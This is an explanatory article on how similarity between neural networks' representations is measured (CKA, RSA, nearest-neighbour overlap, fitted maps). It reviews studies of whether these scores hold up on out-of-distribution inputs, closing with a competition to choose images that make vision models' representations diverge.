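# Why representational similarity between models can fail to transfer from in-distribution to out-of-distribution inputs

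## How two models' representations are compared

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which feed the next layer. A model's representation of an input is the list that one chosen layer produces for it. To measure how similar two models' representations are, researchers run both models on the same inputs, called the probe set, and compute a score from the two sets of representations. A high score means, roughly, that inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

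Interest in these scores has grown since Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Their evidence was that stronger models scored as more similar to each other on fixed sets of images and captions. If that similarity appeared only on inputs resembling the training data, it would support a much narrower claim.

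A representation depends on both the trained model and the input data, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. A similarity score therefore describes two models on a particular set of inputs, called the probe set, and models that are similar on one probe set need not be similar on another. How much the choice of probe set matters depends partly on how the score is calculated.

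### Why the units do not line up

Suppose the probe set has $n$ inputs. Model A's layer has $p$ units (artificial neurons), so its representations form an $n \times p$ table $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit. Model B's layer has $q$ units, so its representations form an $n \times q$ table $Y$. A given row corresponds to the same input in both tables, but a given column has no shared meaning. Hidden neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence, according to *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), and the networks often have different numbers of them. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can develop the same feature in different units. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change a network's output.

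More generally, multiplying a layer's activations $X$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and the next layer's weights by $M^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that a similarity measure still should not treat $X$ and $XM$ as identical for every such $M$. They proved that a measure that does so gives every full-rank representation the same score when the layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs. They also noted that training depends on scale. Networks with different random starts tend to develop similar high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores the size of each direction misses this similarity. They settled on ignoring only rotations (here including reflections and reorderings) and uniform rescaling.

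### Scores built from pairs of inputs

Researchers usually get around the mismatch by comparing inputs with one another within each model, then comparing the results across models. For model A, entry $K_{ij}$ of the Gram matrix $K = XX^{\top}$ is the inner product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The matrix is $n$ by $n$ however many units the layer has, and rotating the representations does not change it. Researchers normally centre the representations before computing the matrix by subtracting their average over the probe set, so even the zero point depends on which inputs they chose.

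Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, treating each as one long vector of $n^2$ numbers. *SOTAlign* (2026) sets out the proof. In the linear version, with $X$ and $Y$ already centred,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

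A case small enough to do by hand has one unit per model and three probe inputs. Let model A's centred activations be −4, 1 and 3, and model B's −3, −1 and 4. The Gram matrices are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}16&-4&-12\\-4&1&3\\-12&3&9\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}9&3&-12\\3&1&-4\\-12&-4&16\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives 529. Each matrix has length 26, so CKA is 529/676, or about 0.78. There is a shortcut. With one centred feature per model the formula collapses to

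$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}=r^2,$$

the squared correlation between the two features. Here $r$ is 23/26, or 0.88, and its square is again 0.78.

If the features of two such models correlate at 0.95 on one probe set, their CKA on that set is about 0.90. If the same features correlate at 0.2 on another probe set, CKA is 0.04, even though the models' weights haven't changed. Squaring makes the drop steeper, so the correlation on the second set is about a fifth of that on the first, while CKA is less than a twentieth.

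With many units, CKA adds up the agreement between every direction of variation in one model and every direction in the other, weighting each by how much variance it carries. A few directions along which the probe inputs differ strongly can therefore almost entirely determine the score. This weighting helped CKA in the test that established it. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts and checked whether each layer's best match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% for one version of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that ignores how much variance each direction carries.

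Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came to machine learning from neuroscience, where matching neurons across brains is just as hopeless. It lists the distance between every pair of probe inputs, $n(n-1)/2$ numbers per model, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(d_A(i,j),\,d_B(i,j)\big)\ \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

The 2013 review *Representational geometry* calls this a trick that removes the need for a correspondence between units. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original version derived its pairwise values from correlations between activation patterns and compared the two lists by rank order. Other versions differ in the details. The three-input example uses ordinary distances, which for pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are 5, 7 and 2 in model A and 2, 7 and 5 in model B. The correlation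 between the two lists is only 0.29. Both models place inputs 1 and 3 farthest apart, but input 2 is close to input 3 in model A and close to input 1 in model B.

Huh and colleagues mostly relied on a looser measure, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, find the set $S_A(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A and the set $S_B(i)$ in model B, count the members they share, divide by $k$, and average over the probe set:

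$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$ in the small example, the models agree on the nearest neighbour of inputs 1 and 3 but not of input 2, so the score is 0.67. The score does not depend on the order of neighbours within a set or on their distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) stresses this gap, because two models can agree on every neighbour without sharing a geometry. Huh and colleagues accepted it deliberately. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity of unrelated things (their example is an orange and Bill Gates) may not matter much.

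The same activations score 0.78, 0.29 or 0.67, depending on the measure. Three inputs are far too few to conclude anything about real models, but the disagreement is not specific to this example. In *ReSi*, a benchmark for 24 such measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) observed that no general ground truth exists for what a similarity score should reflect. They therefore constructed groups of models that ought to differ in a known way, for instance because some had learned from correct labels and others from random ones, and checked which measures could separate the groups. A similarity score of 0.7 means little unless the measure and the probe set are also reported.

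### What unrelated models score

A similarity score also means little without a baseline, because even unrelated models do not score zero on a finite probe set. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated representations of $n$ inputs have an expected mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap of $k/(n-1)$. With $k=10$, that is about 0.01 for 1,024 inputs and 0.05 for 200. The score rises to 1 as $k$ approaches $n$, a limit that *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also notes. For standard CKA, the chance level grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of inputs, so wide layers look alike on small probe sets even when they are unrelated.

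The chance level of CKA depends on the number of inputs, which matters when comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs because the unfamiliar set is often smaller. A researcher who measures CKA on 10,000 training-like images and on 500 unusual ones has changed the chance level as well as the type of input.

Gröger and colleagues correct for chance similarity by shuffling. They pair each input's representation in model A with a randomly chosen input's representation in model B, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. The threshold $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of these chance scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if the observed score $s$ falls below $\tau$. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which inflates the score further because the maximum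 of many chance values is higher than a typical one. Calibrating such a score requires finding the best match across layers in each shuffle too.

### Fitting a map from one model to the other

Instead of avoiding the mismatch between units, one can try to undo it. An alignment map is a function, fitted on the probe set, that carries model A's representations onto model B's. The strict form allows only a rotation $Q$ and looks for the one that minimises $\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$, which mathematicians call the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The permissive form allows any matrix $W$ and reports the share of model B's variance that it predicts:

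$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_W\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}.$$

This second number depends on which model is used to predict the other. Model A's representations may predict model B's well even when B's predict A's badly, for example if A's retain information that was lost in B's.

Fitting the map requires paired examples, or anchors, which are inputs with representations available from both models. The method in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) pads the narrower representation with zeros until the widths match, standardises every feature using the anchors alone, and then solves for the map. In the three-input example, the best linear map multiplies by 0.88 and explains 78% of the variance. This matches the CKA figure only because each model has a single unit.

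The measures differ in what they are blind to. The table assumes Euclidean distances throughout.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the result as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Centred Gram matrices | Rotating either model's representations, rescaling them uniformly, adding a constant vector |
| RSA | Lists of pairwise distances | The same as for CKA |
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap | Identities of the nearest neighbours | The same as for CKA, and any distortion of distances that keeps each input's neighbours |
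| Procrustes rotation | Mismatch left after the best rotation | Rotating either model's representations; also rescaling and shifting, if one normalises and centres first |
| Linear regression | Share of B's variance predicted from A | Any invertible linear change to A; rotating or uniformly rescaling B |

### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as a reference dataset, usually the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The second category therefore includes quite different kinds of input.

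In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that has to work at night, when familiar objects look different. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also includes changes of artistic style. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input unchanged. In semantic shift, new categories appear, as when a classifier with no bicycle class is shown a bicycle. A probe set can contain both kinds of shift.

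Images of random pixels should be treated as a separate kind of out-of-distribution input. They belong to no category, old or new, so neither model's answer can be judged right or wrong. A grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the grain counts as a change of appearance.

Calling an input in-distribution or out-of-distribution assumes one reference dataset, but the two models may have been trained on different datasets. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories, and used the test images of both as probe sets. With either probe set, one group of networks had been trained on the categories shown and the other had never learned to tell them apart. "Out of distribution" could therefore mean unfamiliar to both models or to only one, and there is no reason to expect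 these two cases to affect the similarity score in the same way.

Studies that compare many models need a shared convention for which inputs count as in-distribution. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, examined 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They treated the materials dataset OMat24 as in-distribution, because most of their models that take three-dimensional atomic coordinates had trained on it, and the molecular dataset OMol25 as out-of-distribution. They then checked these labels on one model, whose representations of the molecules fell well outside the cluster of materials and whose energy predictions were worse for the molecules. This is about as careful as such a choice gets, but it is still based on what most of those models had trained on, and the study also included models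 that had trained on molecules.

For large language models, even a majority rule can be hard to apply. They are trained in several stages on different data, and *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes calling an input out-of-distribution with respect to a particular stage. A text may be typical of the data in the first, largest stage but unlike the data in a later one. Outsiders often cannot inspect the first stage's data, so a claim that a text is new to two commercial models is usually an educated guess.

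### Three things that might transfer

Suppose two models have a similarity score of 0.9 on ordinary photographs. Whether their similarity transfers to sketches could mean whether the score stays the same, whether model pairs keep the same similarity ranking, or whether a map fitted between the two models' representations still works. These questions can have different answers.

In the plainest sense, similarity transfers if the score is still near 0.9 on the sketches. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) illustrates how it might not be, using two vision models that represent raccoons alike but sunflowers differently.

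They then test the weaker claim that pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on the other, which requires more than two models. They compute the score for every pair in a large collection, once on each dataset, and correlate the two lists of scores. This correlation, called the similarity consistency, can be high even if the absolute scores change. If three pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on photographs and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on sketches, every score has dropped by 0.3 but the consistency is 1. If the sketch scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, the average is unchanged but the consistency is −1. A preserved ranking may be enough for someone choosing among models, but it is not enough for the Platonic hypothesis, because all the models could become less similar on new inputs while the ranking of pairs stayed the same.

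Transfer of a fitted map means that a map estimated on photographs still maps model A's representations onto model B's when both process sketches. Neither this nor transfer of the score implies the other. Suppose each model has a single unit, and model B's activation equals model A's on every photograph and is its negative on every sketch. Linear CKA is exactly 1 on each set, since squaring removes the sign, yet the map fitted on photographs ("multiply by 1") gives the wrong sign on every sketch. The map can also transfer when the score does not. Suppose model A has two units with activations $a$ and $b$, and model B has two with activations $a$ and $b/10$. One linear map is then exact on every input, but linear CKA is 1 on a probe set where only $a$ varies and about 0.71 on a probe set where $a$ and $b$ vary equally and independently.

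Maps between real models fall somewhere between these cases. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted maps between the final-layer representations of language models, using the training texts of a classification task, and fed the mapped representations into a classifier built for the target model. On new texts from the same task, accuracy fell by at most 5.8 percentage points and usually by less than two. They then added texts from a different dataset and measured how well the classifier's confidence separated familiar texts from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For classifiers trained on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, the map changed this figure by less than 0.01 in all four pairs of models. For TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, it fell from 0.95 to 0.80 in one pair and rose from 0.74 to 0.92 in another. Gorbett and Jana conclude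 that performance was largely preserved overall, which is fair for most of the tasks. But the TREC figures show that a map can look nearly lossless on familiar text and still change how a classifier treats unfamiliar text. Good separation also doesn't establish that the mapped representations match the target model's own, because it measures only how well the classifier's confidence sorts the two kinds of text.

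## What happens to similarity scores when the inputs change

Most of the evidence on how far similarity carries over to new inputs comes from vision models. In the largest study, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues scored every pair of 64 models on 23 image datasets. The scores changed considerably from one dataset to the next, but pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on the others.

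### Sixty-four models on 23 datasets

Of the 64 models, 30 learned to classify labelled images, 20 learned from unlabelled images, and 14 learned to match images with captions. They range from about 12 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All were trained on datasets at least as large as ImageNet-1k, a standard set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Ciernik and colleagues left out models trained on specialised or synthetic images, so their results describe only general-purpose models.

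The datasets are more varied. Ten contain everyday photographs of many kinds of objects, and six cover a single category, such as flowers, pets or aircraft. Of the four specialised datasets, two show the ground from above, one shows retinas and one shows tissue under a microscope. The other three contain facial expressions, textures and scenes from a simulated environment, respectively.

For each model and dataset, the researchers took one vector per image from a layer near the output and scaled it to length one. They computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset. They then correlated the scores from each dataset with those from every other, for all 253 pairs of datasets. Each correlation is a similarity consistency, as defined earlier.

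They capped each dataset at 10,000 images to limit computation. To check that this was enough, they drew 500 random samples of that size from ImageNet-1k and recomputed CKA between six representative models. The scores were stable for every pair of models, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between large datasets. But some datasets had fewer than 10,000 images. The standard training set of Flowers, for example, has only 1,020. The chance level of CKA rises as the number of images falls, so some of the change in absolute scores may come from dataset size.

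### Scores move more than their order

Models can be less similar on their training data than on other inputs, and similarity does not always fall as inputs get further from that data. A group consisting mainly of label-trained classifiers had high similarity on Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, but low similarity on ImageNet-1k. Every label-trained classifier in the study had learned from ImageNet-1k or the larger, related ImageNet-21k, and the comparison used ImageNet-1k's training images. Pets does resemble these models' training data, since ImageNet-1k includes more than a hundred dog breeds. But another group, mainly models trained without labels, was most similar on satellite images and tissue slides, which look very different from ordinary photographs.

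Scores varied across datasets much more for some model pairs than for others. When Ciernik and colleagues plotted each pair's average score against the spread of its scores, they got an upside-down U. Pairs with middling averages varied most, and those with very high or very low averages varied little. This is partly arithmetic, because a pair can only average 0.95 if nearly all its scores are high. The researchers also suspected that CKA might compress differences near its upper limit of 1, so they repeated the analysis after stretching that end of the scale, and the U became more pronounced. A middling score from a single dataset is therefore the least informative, since the same pair could easily score much higher or lower on another dataset.

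The order of the model pairs was steadier. Across the 253 comparisons between datasets, the correlation between two datasets' scores averaged 0.756 and varied with a standard deviation of 0.124. This is a Pearson correlation of the CKA values, so it also depends on the spacing between scores and measures ranking only indirectly.

The paper describes these results in two ways that sound contradictory. It calls the ordering of similarities "largely consistent across datasets", but its conclusion states that "pairwise similarities rarely transfer from one dataset to another". The first statement is about relative position, and the correlation of 0.756 supports it. The second makes sense if it refers to the scores themselves. Someone who reads only the conclusion could think that a comparison on one dataset is useless for predicting another, which the data don't support.

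### Which datasets disagree

Similarity scores generally agreed better between datasets of the same kind than between datasets of different kinds. Agreement was highest among the sets of everyday photographs with many categories. Scores on the aircraft, retina and tissue-slide images agreed poorly with scores on almost all the other datasets. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that scores agree when datasets share visual features, such as a natural object in the middle of the frame, and that each kind of medical image has its own visual structure, but they did not test this explanation directly.

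Unfamiliarity seems a plausible explanation for the medical images, which were probably rare in most of the models' training data. It is a weaker explanation for Aircraft, which contains ordinary photographs of planes, because ImageNet-1k has categories for airliners and warplanes. Aircraft's narrow subject may be part of the reason, since every image shows the same kind of object and the models can differ only in how they represent one plane relative to another. But this can't fully explain the result, because Flowers and Pets also each cover a single kind of thing and did not stand out in the same way.

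Similarity scores on ImageNet-1k also agreed less well with scores on some of the other datasets, though the effect was milder than for Aircraft. It was most noticeable with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small, blurry images whose scores agreed very well with each other. Many CIFAR-10 categories, such as dogs and trucks, have close counterparts in ImageNet-1k, so the mismatch probably comes more from resolution and missing backgrounds than from subject matter. This matters because researchers often measure similarity only on ImageNet.

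The mix of datasets also affects how to read the average of 0.756. Four of the 23, ImageNet-1k and three sets built from its images, are clearly in-distribution for most of the models (37 had trained on ImageNet-1k, and another nine on ImageNet-21k or on both). Only 76 of the 253 comparisons pair one of these four with one of the other 19. Most of the rest pair two datasets that may both be out-of-distribution, such as textures and tissue slides. The average therefore describes the effect of changing the inputs in general. Measuring the effect of moving from in-distribution to out-of-distribution inputs would require starting from ImageNet-1k or its subsets and leaving out the models that had trained on something else.

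### What a correlation of 0.756 leaves open about one pair

A correlation of 0.756 across 2,016 pairs is high, but any one pair's score can still change considerably between datasets. The squared correlation is 0.57, so a linear prediction from the scores on one dataset explains 57% of the variation in scores on another. The typical error of that prediction is $\sqrt{1-0.57}$, or about 0.65, times the spread of the scores, so knowing a pair's score on the first dataset reduces the uncertainty about its score on the second by roughly a third.

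Suppose the scores on both datasets follow a bell curve, and one pair of models is more similar than 84% of the others on the first dataset. This pair should still be well above average on the second dataset, but the 95% prediction interval for its position runs from about the 30th percentile to the 98th. There is about a one in eight chance that the pair will be less similar than average.

The same assumption gives the probability that two randomly chosen pairs of models keep their order:

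$$P(\text{same order})=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

With $r=0.756$, if models A and B are more similar than models C and D on one dataset, they will also be more similar on another dataset 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This falls to 72% if the correlation is one standard deviation lower (0.632) and rises to 84% if it is one standard deviation higher (0.88). These figures only show the rough size of the uncertainty. Real CKA scores won't follow a bell curve exactly, and two pairs whose scores are far apart on the first dataset are less likely to swap order than two whose scores are close.

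The correlation also does not reflect the level of the scores. To predict that a pair of models that scores 0.8 on photographs will score, say, 0.6 on X-rays, researchers need to run at least some models on X-rays to learn how similar models generally are on them.

A further difficulty is that consistency depends on which models are in the collection. Imagine that each pair's score is the sum of a lasting part, which is the same on every dataset, and a part specific to the dataset. If the lasting parts have variance $s^2$ across pairs and the specific parts have variance $e^2$, the expected correlation between two datasets is

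$$r=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.756 corresponds to $s^2$ being about 3.1 times $e^2$. Suppose a researcher is choosing among models that are more alike, so that the lasting differences between pairs have half the spread. Then $s^2$ falls to a quarter of its value and the correlation drops to 0.44, even though each score is as sensitive to the dataset as before. The diversity of Ciernik and colleagues' collection of models favours high consistency, so someone comparing five variants of the same model should expect lower consistency.

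Groups within the collection can have a similar effect. The 2,016 pairs come from only 64 models, and each model appears in 63 pairs. If two caption-trained models are nearly always more alike than a caption-trained model and a classifier, that difference alone will produce a sizeable correlation, even if the order within each group changes. Ciernik and colleagues find that consistency differs between groups of models, mainly according to their training objective.

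### When familiar objects look unfamiliar

Ciernik and colleagues mostly changed what the images showed, so their results leave open what happens to similarity scores when only the objects' appearance changes. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested this in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* and found that the effect depends on the layer.

The study trained four standard convolutional image classifiers twice each on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training images. It then compared the two copies of each classifier layer by layer on ImageNet test images and on 17 altered datasets. The altered datasets cover 16 broad categories, such as bears, boats and clocks, and include sketches, silhouettes, outlines, and images with rotation, inverted colours or added noise. These alterations are examples of covariate shift. Because any difference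 between the copies comes from chance in training, this comparison is cleaner than one between models with different designs or data.

They measured similarity as the correlation between the two copies' activations after the best Procrustes rotation. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the rotation on four-fifths of the images, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. They fitted and scored the rotation separately on each altered dataset, so the experiment tests whether the similarity score transfers, not whether a rotation fitted on ordinary photographs still works on sketches.

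In the early layers, the two copies were about as similar on the altered images as on the ordinary ones. In the later layers, their similarity was already lower on ordinary images, though still above 0.5, and it dropped further on the altered ones. The same pattern appeared in a pair of networks that Kapoor and colleagues had trained without labels.

Their explanation is that early layers detect edges and textures, which hardly change between datasets, while later layers encode features specific to the task. Their paper also contains a less interesting reason for the early layers' stability. The first layers compute a nearly linear function of the image, even before training, and two such functions of the same image are easy to align. Similarity in these layers may transfer simply because the representations are still close to the input. If so, stable early layers are weak evidence that the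 two networks learned the same thing.

The paper's abstract describes the later layers as diverging "in proportion to the distribution shift". The evidence is a positive correlation, across the 17 datasets, between the networks' accuracy on the altered images and the similarity of their later layers. The correlation was minimal in the early layers and grew with depth. Accuracy is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for the size of the shift, because a large change in colour, for example, would count as a small shift if it didn't reduce accuracy.

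The number of images could also affect the scores. Later layers of these networks have many more channels than early ones, and fitting a rotation between wider representations takes more images. If the altered datasets are smaller than the ImageNet test set, the later layers would score lower on them even if the two copies represented the altered images just as consistently. Kapoor and colleagues don't report the number of images in each dataset. Dataset size alone wouldn't explain why similarity follows accuracy, unless the hardest datasets were also the smallest.

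A different experiment avoids this problem by putting familiar and unfamiliar images in the same probe set. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) used a measure that scores each input by comparing its row in one model's Gram matrix with its row in the other's. The researchers distorted 10% of a test set and compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. The distorted images had lower scores than the untouched ones for each type of distortion. The size of the probe set can't explain this difference, since both groups shared the same set. However, the distorted images were a small minority, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distortion from that of rarity, although the researchers also tried other proportions.

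Late layers may not diverge in every kind of network. Kapoor and colleagues also compared small Pythia language models with different random starting weights on ordinary sentences, and found that similarity stayed high through the last layers. They did not test these models on unfamiliar text, so it is unknown whether the late layers would diverge on it.

Kapoor and colleagues found lower late-layer similarity on unfamiliar images, while some models in the larger vision study were most alike on satellite images and tissue slides. The studies used different measures, models and changes to the images. A distorted photograph of a clock still contains the evidence a classifier needs, but two networks may recover different parts of it. Tissue slides may differ mainly in colour and density, which almost any vision model would detect, and a few strong differences are enough to give a high CKA. This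 explanation for the slides is a guess, but it gives a reason not to assume that unfamiliar inputs always lower the score.

### The case for robustness

Other researchers have concluded that similarity is robust to changes of input. Before the larger study, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Comparisons*, compared models on out-of-distribution data and on narrow slices of the training data, such as a single class. The similarity between two models changed in both cases, but relative statements, such as "model A is more similar to B than model C is", changed little "for reasonable datasets". They took this as a sign that similarity measures are a promising tool for studying models in real use.

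Brown and colleagues' claim of robustness is compatible with the finding that similarities rarely transfer and that late layers diverge. They agree that the scores change. Their claim is about order, which the larger study also found largely preserved. The divergence in late layers is a change in the scores, which could affect every pair of networks equally and leave their order unchanged. None of the three studies shows whether a map fitted on familiar inputs still works on unfamiliar ones, which is the third sense of transfer.

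Similarity scores for speech models are also unstable, while their order is fairly stable. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech in 15 languages with a physical reference, rather than with each other. The reference was the arrangement of vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Trained speech and audio models matched this arrangement better than simple measurements of the sound spectrum did, by about 0.05. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved that gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size. Changing the number of vowels from five to 28 moved it by only 0.005.

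A gap that changes by more than its own size could easily change sign in a single language. Even so, Khaous and Wisniewski report that these choices changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models. All of their inputs were recordings of people reading aloud, so the study covers the selection of inputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. It does show that a researcher can get a very different number with the same type of data.

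The evidence for language models is thinner. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) reports CKA for 276 pairings of 23 models on four sets of text: encyclopedia articles, two collections of mathematics problems, and questions that test truthfulness. It mentions that scores from the encyclopedia articles agreed relatively poorly with scores from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is more notable because the 276 pairings include each model paired with itself, and those pairings score high on any text, which tends to raise the agreement. But all four kinds of text are common on the internet, and it would be hard to argue that any of them is out-of-distribution for a large language model.

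The forum post *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data* makes the robustness claim most directly relevant to that hypothesis. It applies an analysis by Huh and colleagues to ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to fall outside ImageNet's categories, and finds that the strong correlations in the original analysis persist. The correlations were much weaker on images of random pixels. The author concludes that the hypothesis holds on out-of-distribution data and that the models share structure beyond their common training data.

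The random images are a useful control, because equally strong correlations there would probably have come from the method and not from anything the models had learned about the world. It is still hard to tell how strong the evidence is. The post describes the analysis as a correlation of alignment scores "across various metrics", which could mean that different similarity measures agreed about which models were alike, not that more capable models were more alike. A reader asked how the author had computed the correlations and how strongly they supported the hypothesis, and the author replied that the write-up was still being refined. The post links to its code but does not report the number of models or the level of the similarity scores.

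The post also cites the models' high-confidence misclassifications of ImageNet-O images as a sign that they fail predictably. A classifier whose only labels are ImageNet's categories can't classify these images correctly, so the errors themselves were guaranteed. It would be more informative to know whether the models made the same errors. Even a careful replication of the trend would not show whether the models were as similar on ImageNet-O as on ImageNet.

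The studies may disagree about how well the order of similarities holds. Brown and colleagues describe the relative changes as small, but in the study with many more models, an average correlation of 0.756 means that nearly a quarter of comparisons between pairs would be reversed. The answer depends largely on which datasets count as reasonable. Photographs of aircraft surely do, unlike random pixels, yet they were among the worst at predicting the order of similarities on other datasets.

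## How the categories in the probe set raise the score

Two models can have a high CKA score almost entirely because both separate dogs from cars. If the probe set contains only dogs, the score can drop sharply, even though both models still represent every dog exactly as before.

### Category averages and deviations from them

Suppose a probe set has eight photographs, four of dogs and four of cars, covering every combination of two poses (facing left or right) and two backgrounds (indoors or outdoors). Model A has two units. The first outputs $\sqrt{a}$ for a dog and $-\sqrt{a}$ for a car, and the second outputs 1 for left-facing and −1 for right-facing. Model B has the same first unit, but its second unit responds to the background instead of the pose. Let $c$, $p$ and $b$ be columns of 1s and −1s that record the category, pose and background of each photograph. The centred Gram matrices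 are then

$$K=a\,cc^{\top}+pp^{\top},\qquad L=a\,cc^{\top}+bb^{\top}.$$

Category, pose and background are uncorrelated across the eight photographs, so $cc^{\top}$, $pp^{\top}$ and $bb^{\top}$ are orthogonal when treated as long vectors, and all three have the same length. Each Gram matrix therefore has a shared part of relative size $a$ and an unshared part of size 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{a^2}{a^2+1}.$$

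If $a=3$, category accounts for three-quarters of the variance in each model and CKA is 0.9. If $a=0.5$, it accounts for a third and CKA is 0.2. The parts the models don't share are the same in both cases. On the four dogs alone, the category unit is constant, so centring removes it and CKA is 0.

The same split works for any representations. Write $X=M+W$, where each row of $M$ is the average representation of that input's category and each row of $W$ is the input's deviation from the average. If $H$ is the matrix that subtracts the average over the probe set, the centred Gram matrix is

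$$K_c=H\left(MM^{\top}+MW^{\top}+WM^{\top}+WW^{\top}\right)H.$$

The first term contains the between-class structure and the last contains the within-class structure. The two mixed terms are zero if the averages and deviations lie along perpendicular directions, as they do in the example. When every input comes from one category, all rows of $M$ are the same, so $HM=0$ and only $HWW^{\top}H$ remains.

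The deviations within each category add up to zero. As a result, one model's between-class term is always orthogonal to the other's within-class term, and the numerator of CKA is a sum of separate contributions from the averages, the deviations and the mixed terms. Which contribution dominates depends on the lengths of the matrices. The length of a centred Gram matrix is $nV/\sqrt{D}$, where $V$ is the average squared length of the centred representations and $D$ is the effective number of directions over which their variance spreads. The between-class part is therefore larger than the within-class part by a factor of

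$$a=\frac{V_M}{V_W}\sqrt{\frac{D_W}{D_M}}.$$

The averages of ten equally spaced categories spread over nine directions. If the deviations spread evenly over 900 directions, the square root is $\sqrt{900/9} = 10$, so $a=3$ when the averages have 0.3 times the variance of the deviations. Category differences then make up less than a quarter of the total variance, but two models that share nothing else still have a CKA of 0.9. With 100 categories and the same variances, $a$ falls to about 0.9 and CKA to about 0.45. All else equal, a few well-separated categories raise the score more than many do.

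Two models that space the categories equally have the same between-class term, up to scale, even if one recognises dogs by their fur and the other by their outline. Kornblith and colleagues observed that models share high-variance directions, which is consistent with this, but those directions may not be the ones that separate the categories.

The example exaggerates the drop in CKA, because the within-class parts of real models are rarely orthogonal. If the cosine between them is $w$, the formula becomes $(a^2+w)/(a^2+1)$, and removing the category differences lowers CKA to $w$ instead of zero.

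### A competition to drive models apart

Re-Align (2026), a workshop on comparing representations at the machine learning conference ICLR, ran a competition that used this mechanism. In its Red Team track, participants chose 1,000 images to make the representations of about 140 vision models as dissimilar as possible. The images had to come from ImageNet's validation set or from ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. The score was one minus the average CKA over all pairs of models. In the Blue Team track, participants chose the 20 models with the highest average CKA on a hidden set of images.

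Re-Align's winning Red Team entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, argues that choosing strange and varied images would raise the similarity between models, because variety brings in category differences on which competent classifiers agree. The team therefore used only dogs and their relatives, with 6,250 candidate images covering 118 breeds and seven kinds of wild canid.

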